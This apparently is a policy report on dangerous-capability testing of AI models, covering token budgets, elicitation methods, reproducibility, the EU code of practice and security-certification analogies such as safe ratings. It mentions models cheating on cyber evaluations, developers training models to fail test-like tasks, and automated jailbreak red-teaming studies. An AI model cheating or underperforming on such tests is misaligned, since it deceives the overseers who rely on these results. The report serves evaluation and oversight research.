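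The study covered only cyber tasks and could not fully separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. Its sample showed that bigger budgets helped, but was too small to estimate exact success rates.

AISI later examined how larger token budgets change time horizons. The best models had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million. The horizon of one recent model, somewhat behind the best, rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. AISI also found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend in the best models' horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the corresponding doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

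The exact figure of 14 hours is uncertain. It exceeds the 12-hour maximum that AISI had given for its suite, so it probably depends on extending the fitted curve past the longest task. The estimates also rest on a small number of models and very few long tasks. But the increase from 2 hours is large enough that a moderate error in the 14-hour figure would not eliminate it.

A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI compared its tasks with software tasks from METR, an American research organisation, and found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs. A task that takes a person ten times as long requires five to ten times as many tokens, depending on the exact relationship. The pattern remained when AISI looked only at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, which suggests that agents use the tokens for necessary work and not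 just for unproductive steps. The longest tasks are often the ones that resemble a serious attack, so the limit cuts off the results that matter most for assessing danger.

With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

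### Results outside cybersecurity

Hacking might be unusually well suited to long attempts, because a model can run an exploit and see at once whether it worked. McFadyen and colleagues therefore studied other kinds of work as well in their June 2026 paper. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks and combined the results with AISI's cyber data. Each model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself. In half of the attempts, the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right.

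The researchers compared the scores at the largest budget that other testers typically use with the scores at their own, larger budget:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
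| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Tokens matter for software too, although the gains on the two software benchmarks were small. Testers already use large budgets there, and when AISI raised the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens on the same two benchmarks, it found an improvement of about 25%. The average gain on FrontierMath is imprecise because gains varied a great deal between models and the study used only 12 problems.

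HealthBench is the real counter-example, because scores barely changed when the researchers increased the token budget more than 600-fold. All six models' scores had levelled off within the typical budget. A likely reason is that a model giving medical advice cannot check its answer, whereas a model writing code can run the code. If the same is true of some dangerous tasks, a modest token budget may be enough to test them. Testers would have to establish this separately for each kind of task.

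Even on HealthBench, the scores levelled off only for the method used in that comparison. When the researchers divided the same number of tokens among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from about 50% to 78%. The higher figure somewhat overstates the benefit to a user, who may not know which of ten medical answers is best. An attacker could often tell which attempt succeeded, for example by trying a stolen password. Testers who see a score level off can therefore conclude that one method has reached its limit, but other methods may still do better.

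To decide whether a score had levelled off, the researchers measured how fast it was still rising at the token limit:

rate at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The researchers measured improvement in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens and treated anything below 1 as a plateau. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still above that threshold at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still above it at 100 million. Of the two that had plateaued, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, was already completing most of the 32 steps. Interpreting a plateau therefore requires knowing the level at which it occurs.

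The paper's figures are probably low, because the researchers used one simple scaffold for every model and did not try to get the best result from each. They describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what methods of this kind can achieve.

### Why no constant correction repairs a fixed test

The amount by which capped tests understate ability has been growing, so laboratories can't keep the cap and adjust every result by the same factor. For example, they couldn't multiply every time horizon by seven just because AISI's estimate for the best models rose from 2 hours to 14.

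Suppose the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 80 days and the horizon at 50 million doubles every 50 days, which fits the doubling times above and the 60% difference between the trends. The ratio between the two horizons then doubles about every 133 days, because 1/50 − 1/80 is about 1/133. If the right correction were a factor of seven today, it would be 14 in less than five months and about 47 after a year. A fixed correction would therefore go out of date even if both trends held steady, which they may not.

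AISI and Irregular both found that newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task to find out why. Newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently, and only sometimes by using fewer tokens. These harder tasks often need a large budget, so tests with a small fixed budget miss a growing share of the progress.

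The shortfall can also differ between models of the same age. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to solve problems within a limit of 4,000 tokens. The trained version scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both could use 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both could use 64,000. A correction based on the original would have badly overestimated the trained version. The effect might be different in much larger models, but the result shows that a developer's training choices can change how much a model gains from extra tokens.

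The ranking of models can also change with the token budget, according to *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026). Laboratories cannot correct for this by adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by it, because that would leave the ranking unchanged. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

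The correction also depends on how the tokens are used. Newer models tend to gain more than older ones from a larger token budget for one long attempt, but they tend to gain less when the tokens are split among several attempts, as McFadyen and colleagues found on all five public benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A laboratory could therefore find that the shortfall is shrinking if it tests repeated attempts, but growing if it tests longer ones.

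Testers can properly correct a new model's score only if they know how that model's score changes with a larger budget, and the surest way to find out is to run the larger test. AISI is looking for ways to forecast the result that take fewer resources, and for a way to tell when a budget is large enough to be informative. In the meantime, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets.

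### OpenAI's attempt to measure a worst case

Tokens are only one part of elicitation. An attacker who has a model's weights can also train it further, which none of the tests above tried. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI published in August 2025, studied how much harm someone could do with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to release. OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity and tested the result, whereas Meta had tested only the released version of Llama 3.

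They described an attacker who has technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This description is a worked example of a reference attacker, and a critic can dispute each part of it.

The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3 to see whether gpt-oss might be dangerous in absolute terms. OpenAI had judged o3, a stronger model available only through its own services, to be below "High", the capability threshold in its safety policy. The researchers also compared the modified model with the best open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to help show whether releasing gpt-oss would give attackers anything they did not already have.

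In biology, the modified gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on capture-the-flag tasks. On OpenAI's five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not substantially advance them. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

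The researchers acknowledge that they may not have found the most the model can do. Their specialist data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and an attacker might add knowledge that OpenAI had removed from the training data. They also did not give the other open-weight models the same treatment, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little to attackers' capabilities.

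The comparison with o3 has a different weakness. It shows that gpt-oss is safe enough only if o3 is below the threshold. OpenAI's judgement about o3 also depended on tests, and those tests assumed that elicitation was adequate. If testers underestimated o3, a model slightly weaker than o3 could still be dangerous.

The study also shows why the risk of detection may limit an attacker as well as money. Wallace and colleagues extended a curve fitted to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional capture-the-flag tasks at least once. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make hundreds of attempts in private. Someone attacking a live network with the same budget would probably be noticed long before making that many.

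Extra computation did little for gpt-oss in the cyber tests. None of the additional methods the researchers tried raised its scores by more than four points. This agrees with AISI's finding that older models gained less from large budgets, but the same may not be true of models released since. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Across AISI's tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months.

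OpenAI cannot recall the weights of gpt-oss, so attackers can apply methods invented after August 2025 to the same model. The study's estimate applies to attackers using the methods available at that date. A developer that relies on such an estimate for an open-weight model has to allow for better methods before release, because repeating the test later would not undo it.

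## The argument that one test cannot be both repeatable and worst-case

The case for thinking that one test cannot be both repeatable and worst-case has three premises:

1. A standard must fix the procedure, because laboratories that follow different procedures will get different results.
2. Only a search that adapts to the model can find the most that the model can do.
3. A fixed procedure becomes known, developers train their models for it, and it falls behind new methods.

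The conclusion is that no single procedure can give results that laboratories can reproduce and also find the worst case.

If a standard fixes every step, testers cannot adapt, so premises 1 and 2 imply a conflict as soon as the standard takes effect. Premise 3 implies that the conflict gets worse over time, because even a procedure that happened to find the worst case for this year's models would probably miss it for next year's.

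People who run ordinary benchmarks face a similar choice. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, but leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find out what the best models can do. Both choices have drawbacks, especially for reproducibility, and testers who tailor the scaffold to each model risk tuning it to the test. A forum post, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, proposes that outside auditors run both a standard setup and the developer's own, and publish both results.

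### Whether laboratories must follow the same steps

Differences in procedure can produce large differences in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. On another benchmark, the developer MiniMax reported that its model's scores differed by 23 percentage points between two software interfaces. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but could not identify how, because testers often do not publish their prompts and temperature.

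Other details matter much less. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on the same science questions, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, chance could explain that range.

The International Network's third joint exercise, on agents, was a more systematic test. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia first agreed a baseline for two open-weight models on two public sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. In the main statistical analysis, neither rewording the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect. Without their Python tool, the models often ran Python from the command line instead. A higher temperature reduced the success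 rate of one model but not the other.

The exercise was small and both models were weak by today's standards, so it does not show that prompts and tools are unimportant in general. But it suggests that finding out which settings change the results, and fixing those, is a sensible way to write a standard.

Laboratories may not need to follow identical steps. A standard could instead specify how much effort testers must make, as some security standards do, or how competent they must be, as the EU's code of practice does through rules on staff, time and access. It could also specify what they must record, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) does for reports on chemical and biological tests. Such records are valuable because, as *EvalCards* (2025) points out, outsiders cannot verify a result when the report omits details of the method.

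UK AISI has standardised part of its elicitation work in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". Researchers who follow its checklist set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures, work through prompting techniques that might help, and report negative results as well as positive ones. AISI introduced it to make experiments more reproducible and comparable. The more creative parts remain "evolving norms", so two researchers who follow the checklist could still write different prompts and get different scores.

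If one tester finds a dangerous success, however, the other can check it by replaying the run. AISI's testing software, Inspect, keeps detailed logs that make this easier. Someone still has to examine what the model did, because the success may have come from cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A confirmed success can be strong evidence even when the search that found it cannot be repeated. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for its strength. If a procedure produces a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 1/ε. With a false-success rate of 5%, the odds rise by a factor of 20.

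Premise 1 therefore holds when a standard is meant to produce comparable scores, though only for the settings that matter, but not when the result is a specific finding that others can replay. A failed search produces no finding to replay, yet developers often have to rely on failed searches to show that a model is safe to release.

### Whether a search can be written down

A chess program's moves depend on its opponent, but its code can stay the same from game to game. In the same way, a standard can fix the rule for a search and let the steps vary with the model. For example, a standard might tell laboratories to:

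1. test the model with 2.5 million tokens per task;
2. double the budget and test again;
3. stop when the score is rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens;
4. report the score at every budget.

One model might reach the stopping point at 5 million tokens and another at 500 million, but any laboratory with enough money could apply the same rule to both. AISI already comes close to this by testing models across a range of token budgets. METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is enough, without the complete curve, when testers have spent a reasonable amount and spending more barely changes the result, but that a measure of ability must account for spending when extra spending raises the score substantially.

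Testers can choose other settings by rule as well. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends trying different settings for each model on a few representative tasks, then using the best ones for that model's full test. Two laboratories following this advice could use a different temperature for each model and still test any given model in roughly the same way.

A written search procedure can even generate its own prompts. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used an existing method in which one language model attacks another and software refines the attacker's prompts over several rounds. They kept the attacking model, the method and the random seed the same throughout. Another team with the same models and software could repeat the search, apart from the small hardware variations that affect any test.

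Premise 2 is therefore compatible with a fixed procedure if that procedure is a rule for searching. But a written rule covers only the kinds of method its writers thought to include. A rule that varied prompts and token budgets would not have produced the Project Naptime scaffold, which made GPT-4 Turbo much better at exploiting memory errors. People had to design that scaffold before a standard could include it in later tests.

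### How much human experts still add

The need for expert elicitation seems to be falling for some tasks. Epoch AI found that the choice of scaffold matters most for weaker models. McFadyen and colleagues got large gains from stronger models with one simple scaffold and more tokens. In AISI's tests on the cyber range Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra needed no human help.

Very large amounts of computation can also replace some of the testers' work. AISI cites MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress, which earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. Unlike expert judgement, a token budget is easy to specify in a standard.

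These examples come from software and hacking, where feedback is quick and reliable. Automated search has less of this feedback to guide it in much of biology, and experts may still add a great deal there.

Experts also notice faults in the test itself. In the joint exercise, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. On one task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt gave the wrong name for a file. A second laboratory that ran the same test files would have reproduced the error along with the score.

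Automated searches also depend on human choices. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions given to people and to automated attackers varied widely. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and used them to launch 22,500 automated attacks on five open-weight models.

The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions described the harm very broadly or very specifically than when they were moderately specific. Short and long instructions both did better than medium-length ones. Success rates tended to be higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined the harm. The same patterns appeared when a frontier model was both attacker and target.

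The study measured how often attacks produced harmful output, so these effects may differ in size in a capability test. Any automated search also needs a person to decide what to look for, and it is less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to include.

Nobody knows exactly how much experts add in a dangerous-capability test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that human and automated attacks are both important for testing a model's defences, but that comparing them fairly is difficult because people's skills vary widely and human attempts are far more expensive. To settle the question for capabilities, someone would have to give an expert team and a written search the same model, target and budget. On current evidence, written searches can carry out much of a familiar kind of attack, at least in cybersecurity. The case for experts is stronger for thinking of new kinds of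 attack or working out why a test failed.

### How a fixed test goes out of date

Unlike with most benchmarks, a developer has an incentive to score low on a dangerous-capability test, because a high score may mean stricter safeguards or a delayed release. If the tasks are public, the developer could train a model to fail tasks that look like the test while leaving the underlying ability largely intact. Leaked solutions could also cause a false alarm by inflating a model's score.

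Keeping the tasks secret reduces both problems. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold test items under controlled access, since public tests gradually lose their value. The EU's code of practice, as published by the European Commission, also gives some protection, because its signatories promise not to train their models on the inputs or outputs of certain independent tests without the evaluators' permission. Evaluators still have to trust the developer to keep that promise if it hosts the model and receives every prompt. Secrecy also limits reproducibility, because only laboratories with access to the items can repeat the test.

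Even when the tasks are kept hidden, other parts of the procedure can become outdated. A token limit that is generous for one generation of models, for example, could be too low for the next. In the joint exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, and both models had reached diminishing returns before 1 million. A committee that relied on these results could reasonably have fixed the limit at 2.5 million, although AISI had warned that more capable models might need a higher one. AISI and Irregular found that newer models could make good use of 50 million tokens, but the tasks were different, so this is only a rough comparison.

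The usual remedy is to revise the standard on a schedule, but each revision makes old and new scores harder to compare. AISI estimates faster progress when it uses a larger token limit, so a regulator that raised the limit might think progress had sped up when only the test had changed.

Laboratories can reduce this problem by running the old and new versions on the same models at each changeover. Even at 50 million tokens per attempt, running AISI's capture-the-flag tasks on one more model costs a few thousand dollars, which is trivial for a major developer. The comparison is less useful if older models are no longer available, or if the best new models solve nearly everything in the old version.

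A standard could also specify a rule for setting the token limit instead of a fixed number. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which it would find by checking whether more computation still lets a model complete harder tasks. Such a rule would stay useful longer than a limit of 2.5 million or 50 million tokens, although it would not add new tools or attack methods to the test.

Premise 3 is a strong objection to a test that nobody updates, but a weaker one to a test with hidden tasks and regular revisions. The main doubt is whether committees can revise a test fast enough. Work on the ISO document about red teaming began in April 2025 and had not finished by December 2026. Over a similar period, the best models' time horizons on AISI's hacking tasks doubled several times. A workable standard would probably need to keep its tasks, token limits and tools in an annex that a technical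 body could update without reopening the whole document.

### Why two expert teams might disagree

Some disagreement between expert teams comes from the amount of effort they make. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and each day of probing has an independent 2% chance of finding a way to bring it out. A team that works for n days will find one with probability

p = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If two teams work separately for the same number of days, one will succeed and the other will fail with probability 2p(1 − p). The results for different amounts of effort are:

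| Days per team | A given team succeeds | Both succeed | Both fail | The teams disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | less than 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| 20 | 33% | 11% | 45% | 44% |
| 100 | 87% | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 200 | 98% | 96.5% | less than 0.1% | 3.5% |

Part of the apparent irreproducibility, which an observer might blame on the subjectivity of expert probing, comes from too little effort. The teams disagree 44% of the time when they have 20 days each but nearly always agree when they have 200, although the experts and their methods are no better.

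However, teams can agree without making an adequate effort. Two teams that each work for one day agree 96% of the time, almost as often as the 200-day teams, but they agree because both have missed the danger. A standard that rewarded laboratories only for agreeing could therefore encourage them to do very little testing.

A regulator can also combine the teams' results. If it accepts any success that a replay confirms, there is a 55% chance that at least one of two 20-day teams will find the danger. Ten such teams do as well as one team working for 200 days. Disagreement between teams then matters less, because one team's confirmed success outweighs another's failure.

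On the same figures, a failed 200-day search is much stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failed 20-day search. Suppose replay rules out false successes and a regulator initially gives the model a 50% chance of having the ability. A failed 20-day search lowers that probability only to 40%, while a failed 200-day search lowers it to about 2%.

In practice, nobody would know that the daily chance was 2%. Kaur proposes using a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability and measuring how often it succeeds. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

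Kaur also warns against treating every prompt in an expert search as a separate test. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has conducted one trial. An independent repetition has to start over with a different operator or random seed, and without information from the first search.

Days of real probing are not independent either. A team may become more likely to succeed as it learns about the model, or less likely as it runs out of ideas.

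A shared blind spot is a more serious problem. Suppose that in 30% of cases the only approach that works is one that neither team would consider, because they have had similar training or use the same tools. Extra time does not help in those cases. Two 200-day teams would now agree about 98% of the time, slightly more often than before, but 30% of the time they would both miss the danger. A failed 200-day search would lower the regulator's estimate from 50% to only about 24%, rather than to 2%.

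Feffer and colleagues' results suggest that the wording of a brief affects what a search finds. A standard that gives every team the same brief may therefore improve agreement but also make the teams more likely to miss the same things. Using teams with different backgrounds, instructions and tools would reduce that risk, although their results might then agree less often.

### Reproducibility and elicitation in the EU's code of practice

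The EU's code of practice includes both aims, in consecutive parts of one appendix. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and xAI has signed the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules. Under Appendix 3.1, signatories must make sure their model evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result is accurate in the test setting, and external validity means roughly that it is a good guide to behaviour elsewhere.

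Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and minimises the risk of underestimating the model. The code's examples include changing the amount of computation, scaffold, tools and prompts, and training the model further. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers relevant to the risk. They must also match the way they expect people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent tools.

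The code's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond established best practice. A developer therefore cannot satisfy Appendix 3.2 indefinitely by following a procedure from 2025.

The European Commission's published text defines reproducibility as "the ability to obtain consistent model evaluation results using the same input data", techniques, code and conditions. This is a fairly modest requirement, because a second laboratory only has to get consistent results with the elicitation method that the first laboratory found, and does not have to find the best method itself.

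The code lists several ways to show reproducibility. A developer might have independent experts review or repeat its tests, or use public tools and technical standards. It might also securely give the AI Office adequate amounts of its test data, code, documentation and elicitation techniques.

This last option partly reconciles the two appendices, because the developer can adapt its methods freely while the AI Office can still reproduce the result. Suppose a developer spends two months adapting its methods to a new model and finds that, with one scaffold and a particular set of prompts, the model can complete 20 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The developer gives the AI Office the scaffold, the prompts and the settings, along with access to the same version of the model. The AI Office runs the test several times and gets similar scores.

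But the AI Office has confirmed only how well the model performs with that method. If the developer stopped too early, the AI Office would reproduce the underestimate. By starting from the developer's materials, it could also overlook the same things the developer did. Sharing the methods meets the code's definition of reproducibility, but cannot by itself show that the elicitation was good enough for Appendix 3.2.

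It does give the AI Office a way to compare the developer's tools, budget and techniques with those of a likely attacker, and officials could then try to improve on the developer's methods. A record of failed approaches would be almost as useful for this as the final scaffold, because it would show how widely the developer had searched, but the code's list does not specifically mention one. The AI Office has at least some experience of running such tests from taking part in the joint cyber exercise.

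Other parts of the code make up for some of what a reproducible test would miss. Developers must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour and the limits of a model's capabilities. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation. The code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, at least initially. This is the hardest judgement, because the margin should depend on how much the tests missed.

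Read literally, Appendix 3 requires open-ended testing to be reproducible, because it applies to the evaluations that the code requires, and those include open-ended testing. It makes more sense to require that others can reproduce the findings from the developer's records, since few developers could comply if a second team of experts had to discover the same things.

The code's reporting rules support this reading. Developers must describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Five random samples will usually miss a rare success, but developers must also supply any records that materially affect the understanding of a risk, which should include a rare success if it is dangerous.

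Outsiders can check much less. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares what eight developers have reported about elicitation with Appendix 3.2, but this depends on what the companies choose to publish. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), addressed to a leading AI research conference, points out that the prompts and elicitation methods needed to repeat a safety test may themselves be sensitive. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organisations published their own evaluations. Key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, however, and independent researchers could not reproduce the main safety claims.

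Secure release to the AI Office is a reasonable way to protect such material, because the office must keep it confidential. But the public then has to rely on the office both to repeat what the developer did and to search for what the developer missed.

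## Fixing the attacker's effort instead of the steps

The EU's code of practice requires developers to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, but gives no scale for measuring those abilities. People who certify safes, secure chips and banks' defences have worked on a similar problem for decades. They need tests that different laboratories can run, but real attackers change their approach as they go. Their standards therefore specify the attacker's effort and let the testers choose the steps. Effort covers how many people attack, for how long, with which tools and with how much inside knowledge.

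Such a requirement can be short. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners*, a safe for small stocks of the most tightly controlled drugs must withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of entry that leaves no trace, 20 man-hours of lock manipulation and 20 man-hours of radiological attack, or meet an equivalent specification.

### Safes

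Under UL 687, the main American standard for safes, the testers' effort is set in advance, and a safe passes if they don't get in. The class names listed in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) describe the attack. Testers attack the door and front of a TL-15 safe with tools for 15 minutes, and the door and body of a TXTL-60X6 safe with torches, explosives and tools for 60 minutes. The clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. For a TL-30 rating, two testers have 30 minutes and may add power saws and abrasive cutting wheels to the TL-15 tools (American Security Safes, *A TL Rated Safe Guide*).

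UL's *Testing Looks for Easy Way to Rob an ATM* (2019) describes an attack under a related standard for cash machines. Two testers first examined the lock, hinges and door from the inside, because some burglars have inside knowledge. Then, using drills and an eight-pound sledgehammer, they knocked some screws out of place and opened the container in under 11 minutes. A machine that fails this way goes back to its manufacturer for redesign. Another team might never have thought of the screws, but it could repeat the attack once UL had recorded it.

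Under the European standard, EN 1143-1, testers score the attack after it succeeds. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition. The testers study the safe and its technical drawings, and may make exploratory attacks that do not count toward the required number of tests. They then plan the attack they expect to give the safe its lowest score. They leave in place optional features that weaken the safe, but remove or disable features that would strengthen it, such as time locks, much as AISI disables a model's safeguards.

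The standard limits the attack in some detail. Only two operatives and the team leader may work on the safe, and only two people at once. They may strike at most 250 two-handed hammer blows in a test, and may not use two electric tools at the same time. To show that they have gained complete access, they can pass a block of a set size, such as a cylinder 350 mm across, through the hole they have made. The score is:

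resistance value = (working time in minutes × highest tool coefficient) + sum of the tools' basic values

A tool's coefficient is higher if its noise, smoke or other effects make discovery more likely. Its basic value reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use. Suppose a team makes a large enough hole in six minutes, using tools whose highest coefficient is 10 and whose basic values total 35. The resistance value is 6 × 10 + 35, or 95 units. Grade II requires 80 units for complete access and grade III requires 120, so the safe could be grade II at best. With heavier tools, the team might need only three minutes, but a coefficient of 15 and basic values totalling 60 would give a score of 105. The testers have to look for the attack with the lowest score, which may not be the fastest.

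A second laboratory can use the same tool list and formula and repeat a recorded attack on another safe of the same design, but it may not choose the same attack on its own. The 2012 edition warns that the results and their repeatability depend on the testing team's skill, and EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body, repeats the warning for the 2019 edition. To make results more consistent, the standard advises laboratories to seek accreditation and take part in audits, cooperative tests and experience-sharing events. It does not set a limit on how far two teams' results may differ.

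Safe testers have more reproducible methods. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), from a European security association, compares more than 50 standards, including some that use a machine to carry out the attack. One machine, for example, strikes security glass with an axe a fixed number of times. Different laboratories usually get the same result from such tests. But a lock that survives an automated drill may still fail against a skilled burglar, who can adjust to how the lock responds. ESSA reports that machine testing has never won support as the standard for a complete product. Countries that wrote entirely new standards over the previous 40 years usually chose risk-based scoring, the approach used in EN 1143-1. ESSA accepts that the values assigned to each tool under this approach are subjective and need rechecking every few years.

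Rules about effort can also exclude an effective attack. EN 1143-1 does not let testers pick or manipulate the lock during a tool attack, because a separate standard covers locks. *Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) points out that most American commercial safes have locks that a practised person can open by manipulation without leaving evidence, even when the container itself is strong. A dangerous-capability standard that allowed testers only to write prompts would have a similar gap, because an attacker with the model's weights could also train it further.

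### Attack potential in computer security

Common Criteria is an international system under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as firewalls and smartcards. Evaluators follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which ISO and the IEC publish as ISO/IEC 18045. They score the effort an attack takes, called its "attack potential". *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) lists the five factors in this score: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the target, window of opportunity and equipment. The developer states how capable an attacker the product should resist, and the evaluators check whether it does.

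A slide deck from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, gives the range of points for most factors. An attack scores 1 point for time if it takes less than a week and 19 if it takes more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of experts in several fields, and knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for the developer's most critical secrets. Opportunity runs from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access.

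Suppose a team of experts in several fields breaks into a product in six days, with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment. The attack scores 1 point for time, 8 for expertise and 0 for each of the other three factors, a total of 9. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* lists 0 to 9 points as "basic", 10 to 13 as "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 as "moderate" and 20 to 24 as "high". This attack is therefore at the top of the lowest band, but if it also required the developer's most critical secrets, it would score 20 and count as "high".

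Anyone can replay the attack and check the addition, but the points depend on a judgement about what a real attacker would need, so two evaluators who agree about what happened can still give different scores. An attack that takes between one and two weeks gets 2 points for time. If one evaluator thinks a real attacker would need six days and another thinks eight, only the second will give those 2 points, which brings the total to 10 and puts the attack in a higher band. The search for the attack is also as open-ended as that of a team trying to break into a safe.

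Certification bodies try to make these judgements more consistent with worked examples. IPA, the government agency that runs Japan's scheme, has a guide with concrete attack scenarios and a calculation for each. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a separate guide for one class of equipment, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). The existence of such guides suggests that the general table leaves evaluators too much room for interpretation. The guides do not measure how often evaluators agree, so a committee that borrowed the method for AI would need to measure that itself, for example by sending the same ten recorded attacks to several laboratories and comparing their scores.

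Smartcard evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) requires this distinction because, for example, someone may publish a script for the attack on the internet. Evaluators then add the two scores, since both kinds of work are part of the complete attack.

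The distinction would be very useful for AI, but adding the scores could mislead. A skilled team might need three months to build a scaffold that makes a model good at hacking, while someone who downloads that scaffold might need an afternoon to use it. Only the first attacker has to find the method. A dangerous-capability report should therefore give both figures separately, and a regulator worried about widespread misuse should focus more on the effort needed to use a known method.

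Evaluators can also fix the effort before they begin, as testers do under UL 687. iTeh's *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a European standard, EN 17640. The standard defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work in each task, so that an evaluation takes a planned amount of time.

### Why the American scheme prescribed its tests

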